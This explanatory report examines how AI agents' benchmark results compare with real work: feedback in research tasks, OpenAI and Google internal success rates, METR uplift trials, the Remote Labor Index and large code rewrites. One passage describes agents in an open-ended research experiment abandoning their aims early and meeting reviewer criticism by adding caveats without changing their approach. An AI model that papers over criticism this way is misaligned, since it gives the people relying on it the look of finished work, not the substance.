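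The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate has not increased. So models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly.

They reached those results mostly by combining and adjusting known methods. A language model classified 540 of the AI's final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' final submissions contained none either, so this shows that the tasks reward good use of existing ideas, not that models are less inventive than people.

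The transcripts also showed a weakness in the models' judgement. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

### How much does feedback explain?

The results from TasteVal and the judgement tasks seem to contradict each other, since designing a good experiment also takes judgement. Feedback most likely explains the difference. In TasteVal, scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and the researcher sees a score that closely predicts the final one. A poor idea uses up one experiment, and the model can then try something else. A model that designs an evaluation for METR gets little indication of whether anyone will find it useful.

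| Test | Feedback during the work | Who or what judges the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A reliable score for each submission | A program | Opus 5.5 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| SWE-bench Verified, reviewed by maintainers | Whatever tests the agent can run, but no comments from maintainers | Maintainers | About half of the passing code rejected |
| Designing evaluations for METR | Little | METR's researchers | None considered useful |
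| TASTE | None | Agreement with researchers | 60%, against 77% for people |

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this explanation by making messier versions of four tasks. They still told the models that a hidden score existed, but not how it was calculated, and gave them no scores along the way. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost at least half of their efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

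The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had done only the original versions. Without a score to guide them, the experts would presumably have been less efficient too.

When the score was hidden, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the final score poorly. Making a good substitute for missing feedback is a skill, and Opus 5, the newer model, was better at it. Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and more than nine times as efficient without it. Hiding the score lowered performance but gave no sign of slower progress between models, a pattern also seen with METR's messiness ratings.

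Another experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests why models rely on feedback so much. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best models' accuracy was only about halfway between that of a naive guess that the score wouldn't change and the limit set by random variation. Models could still do well in TasteVal because they could run experiments and see the results, so they didn't have to predict them accurately.

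Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Even the messier versions of TasteVal ended in a number that a program could calculate, and developers can train models on similar problems much more easily than on designing evaluations that a researcher would find useful. A lack of feedback during training may therefore matter as much as a lack of it during the task, but hiding the score tests only the second. TasteVal also sets the problem in advance, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their tasks at 7.5 on METR's messiness scale, about twice the average of METR's original suite, but acknowledge that their tasks lack some of the most important features of real research.

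The standards also differ. TasteVal compares models with people, while "useful" is an absolute standard that many human designs might also fail to meet. Similarly, the maintainers rejected 32% of code that their own projects had adopted. The "useful" result would be easier to interpret if reviewers judged a mix of human and AI designs without knowing which were which.

A stronger test of feedback's role would vary only how soon it arrives. Models and experts could do the same task and get a score after ten minutes, after a day or not at all. If models lost their lead over experts as the delay grew, slow feedback would be a particular problem for AI. If both slowed down equally, the poor results on judgement tasks would need another explanation, such as the choice of what to work on.

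## What do records of agents doing real work show?

In the tests so far, an evaluator chose the tasks. A company whose staff use agents all day has logs of what people asked for and how the work turned out. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish figures from their logs.

### OpenAI's and Google's internal figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers coding agents in the company's research organisation, which includes infrastructure engineers and project managers as well as scientists. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

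The success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks include 30 clear successes, 35 clear failures and 35 uncertain cases, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

The September figures also count successes that needed help. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. These interventions are useful context for OpenAI's claim in the same report that it now had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but "under human direction".

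A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier* and estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work matters even more than its length. The update and a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give these success rates:

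| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

By broad category, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower.

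Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period, so it can't show a trend. Some Google employees doubt that the model's benchmark results match what it can really do, especially in building websites and apps, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which cites Bloomberg. Others at the company think it has caught up with its rivals.

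### Sixteen minutes or a working week?

These success rates look low beside GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week. Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The two figures being compared should use the same success rate. Dividing 40 hours by 16 minutes gives a ratio of 150, but 40 hours is a 50% horizon. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% success. That is plausible because 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon between seven and ten hours.

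Still, Naam extrapolates the nine hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. A five-point error in a model's score would therefore change the ratio by a factor of two.

The OpenAI side of the ratio is harder to interpret, for several reasons.

### Whose 16 minutes?

Suppose a training job at OpenAI crashes whenever someone restarts it from a saved copy. The engineer who wrote the restart code remembers a similar bug and fixes this one in 20 minutes. A good outside programmer needs three hours, mostly to learn how the code works. A company might log this as a 20-minute task, but METR would rate it at three hours because its contractors are new to each project.

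An agent usually starts out more like an outsider, so it might well fail at a task its user considers short. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, Naam's 16 minutes would correspond to between 80 minutes and almost five hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to roughly two- to sevenfold.

Naam accepts that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast, but argues that a 33-fold gap is too large for this to explain. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of 3.3 unexplained, but it would account for about 3.3 of the 5.0 doublings that separate the two figures, and forecasters usually measure progress in doublings.

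Kwa and colleagues allowed for an error of about this size in their original study. They argued that even if their horizons were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

This correction applies only if OpenAI estimated the time for someone who already knows the code. The September report describes this person just as "a human". If the estimates are for a skilled programmer who is new to the code, they already include the time to learn it, and most of the 33-fold gap needs another explanation. OpenAI could check which kind of person the estimates fit by timing both its own staff and outside contractors on a sample of the logged tasks.

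### Requests that nobody could fulfil

METR repairs or removes tasks when it finds that their instructions are confusing. Nobody screens the requests that agents get in real work, where a researcher might type "make the loader faster" and then leave. Some of these requests are too vague, some are impossible, and some fail because a tool breaks.

Such requests strongly affect an 80% horizon. If 20% of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so an agent that made any mistakes would have no 80% horizon. Naam's 16-minute figure is longer than OpenAI's data imply because it already adjusts for these requests and for tool errors.

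A rough calculation shows how much the size of the adjustment matters. It assumes that tasks in OpenAI's two groups took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's logistic curve through the success rates. The horizon is then the task length at which an agent completes 80% of the requests that are possible.

| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October |
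|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 16-minute figure in the first row matches Naam's estimate only by coincidence, since his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. All these figures are extrapolations from tasks of at least two hours, so they aren't accurate to the minute. But impossible requests could plausibly change the result by a factor of two or three, which is too little to explain the whole gap.

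### Is the gap growing?

Naam also claims that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

The first row of the table is consistent with this, since the horizon rose from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. But with 20% impossible requests, it more than doubled in that time. The 50% horizon, which is closer to the measured success rates, also gives a better picture of progress. With no impossible requests, it rose on the same curves from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's recent doubling times of three to four months, but faster than the seven months of the original trend.

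The gap is probably growing, but how fast depends heavily on the chosen success rate and on the impossible requests. Growth rates can also differ because people change what they ask for.

### What people choose to delegate

OpenAI's logs contain only tasks that someone gave to an agent. Researchers presumably avoid handing over work they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes agents look better than they would on all of a researcher's work. Researchers may also stop logging simple jobs as separate tasks once an agent can do them as part of a larger task, which would make agents look worse.

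The mix of tasks that researchers delegate changes as models improve, and OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise since March. Suppose researchers delegate only the monitoring of training runs, which agents complete successfully 79% of the time, and inference code, which they complete successfully 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks to 60%, overall success rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either task.

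OpenAI reported in September that agent use had grown in every category of research since January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, where agents do best. That growth may have raised the overall success rate. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate if those tasks are harder in ways that the time estimates miss.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of work. Better still, it could give its current agents the requests from March. Until it runs a test like these, the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the agents' ability improved.

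Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Naam is right that a horizon of a working week doesn't show what agents can do unaided inside a company. But his 33-fold gap reflects differences in people, requests and success criteria as well as any real weakness of the agents, so it doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate ability.

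### Do agents make people faster?

A success rate doesn't show how much time an agent saves, because someone may spend longer explaining a task and checking the result than they would have spent doing the work. METR has therefore tried to measure the time saved directly.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' knowledge of their own code probably contributed to this result, since it made them fast and the AI tools lacked it.

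The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it used tools from early 2025, when the best agents had time horizons of about an hour. METR began a second trial with newer tools, and Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, summarises the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
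|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, saving two hours in total. If the developer withholds those four tasks from a trial because doing them without AI would be painful, the trial will measure no saving.

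The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI probably helps most, whereas OpenAI's logs contain only tasks that people wanted to delegate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in the first trial, but it can't tell from the data how much more.

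One solution is to let everyone use AI and vary the model instead. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

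Random assignment to a model removes much of the incentive to drop out, and a fixed task stops people from choosing work that suits the AI. But the pilot can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. The task also has an exact score, the program's running time, so the speed-up could be quite different for work that is harder to judge.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance jobs from fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or at least 25 hours each on average. The agent gets the whole project and must deliver work that a client could have paid for.

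Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good. The review is holistic, so an agent gets no credit for a good floor plan if the client also ordered a 3D model and the file won't open.

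The latest results, from July 2026, come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The numbers of projects are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

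The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 240. The mismatch is trivial compared with chance variation, which could easily move the score four or five percentage points either way.

Fable 5 completed six times as many projects as the best agent had less than eight months earlier. Part of this gain may come from better scaffolds, which the evaluators introduced along with the newer models. The completion rate is still low for a model of that generation, since Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's software tasks. The projects average 25 hours, but a few very long ones could be raising that average, and length alone probably doesn't explain the low score. Much of the work is visual, and the horizons METR measured outside software in 2025 could be many times shorter than those for software.

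Even a much higher score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents that score higher on the index to be more useful in practice, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already written the brief and collected the files before the agent starts. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, deal with the planning office and change the design when the budget falls.

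### Rewriting a program that already works

Some of the largest jobs that agents now help with are rewrites of existing software. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon to translate programs from C and C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the programs range from libraries with tens of thousands of lines of code to Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, which has more than 800,000 lines.

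Success is defined unusually completely for a rewrite, because the new program should do what the old one does. One of the libraries, re2, searches text for patterns. An agent can run the old and new versions on the same million searches, and any difference in the results points to a mistake. The agent gets fast, reliable feedback without asking anyone what the program is for.

A new program that gives the same results as the old one might still run slowly or be too badly organised to maintain. Google therefore audits the rewrites automatically and manually, and tests them in simulated environments before using them.

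Rewriting 800,000 lines doesn't show that an agent has a time horizon of years, even though the job could take a team of people that long. Under METR's rule, work that splits easily into independent pieces counts as only as long as one piece. Agents can translate many files separately, as long as the files still fit together afterwards. The hard part is probably fixing the ones that don't, for instance when two parts of the program share memory in a way that Rust forbids. The number of lines is a poor guide to how long those problems would take a person.

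Success also depends on whether the goal is to preserve a program or to improve it. In another internal test, Argon worked for 11 hours on a Google project of about 205,000 lines of code and proposed six changes to make it faster. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 Argon es la nueva bestia de Google para el trabajo pesado*, Google's reviewers accepted two and rejected the other four because they might break something or weren't useful enough. The accepted changes cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and the time to load the software by 21%.

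An automatic speed test might have accepted all six. But the 11 hours were worthwhile if the reviewers needed only an hour or two to find the good ones.

### Research with no program to copy

At the other extreme, agents work on questions that nobody has answered yet and no program can score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors listed their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the people judging their work had spent months on the same questions.

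The authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon gave these up after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and changed their approach little after that. Each finished with time to spare and more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

The agents also had feedback from AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something different. Slow or missing feedback may therefore not explain most of the difficulty with open-ended work, because an agent also has to know what to do with criticism that doesn't come as a score.

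Two papers are very little evidence, and the authors knew they were reviewing an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A fairer test would mix in papers by other human researchers who had the same question and six days to work on it, since most of those would probably disappoint the authors too.

OpenAI's researchers rarely let agents decide what to research. High-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote there in August. The 46% success rate on delegated tasks is therefore almost no evidence of how well an agent would make such decisions.

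### From a test score to a workplace

Large differences between models seem to carry over from tests to real work. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.6, and the newer Fable 5 scored higher still. People in METR's pilot also worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. Small differences are less reliable. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by five freelance projects out of 240, which could easily be due to chance.

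Success rose over time on OpenAI's delegated tasks and on freelance projects, as it did on benchmarks, although the rates of growth aren't directly comparable.

A benchmark time horizon doesn't carry over to an employer's own work without a conversion factor, which the employer would have to measure. The employer could take 100 finished tasks with known staff times, restore the files to their starting state, and give the agent the original requests. If the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks that take staff two hours, and its benchmark horizon is 40 hours, the conversion factor is 20. A new model with a benchmark horizon of 80 hours should then have a horizon of about four hours on the same kind of work.

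That forecast would hold only if the factor stayed constant across models, which nobody has shown. The employer would also need a separate factor for each kind of work and each success rate; at OpenAI, for example, a single factor for monitoring and inference code would be wrong for both.
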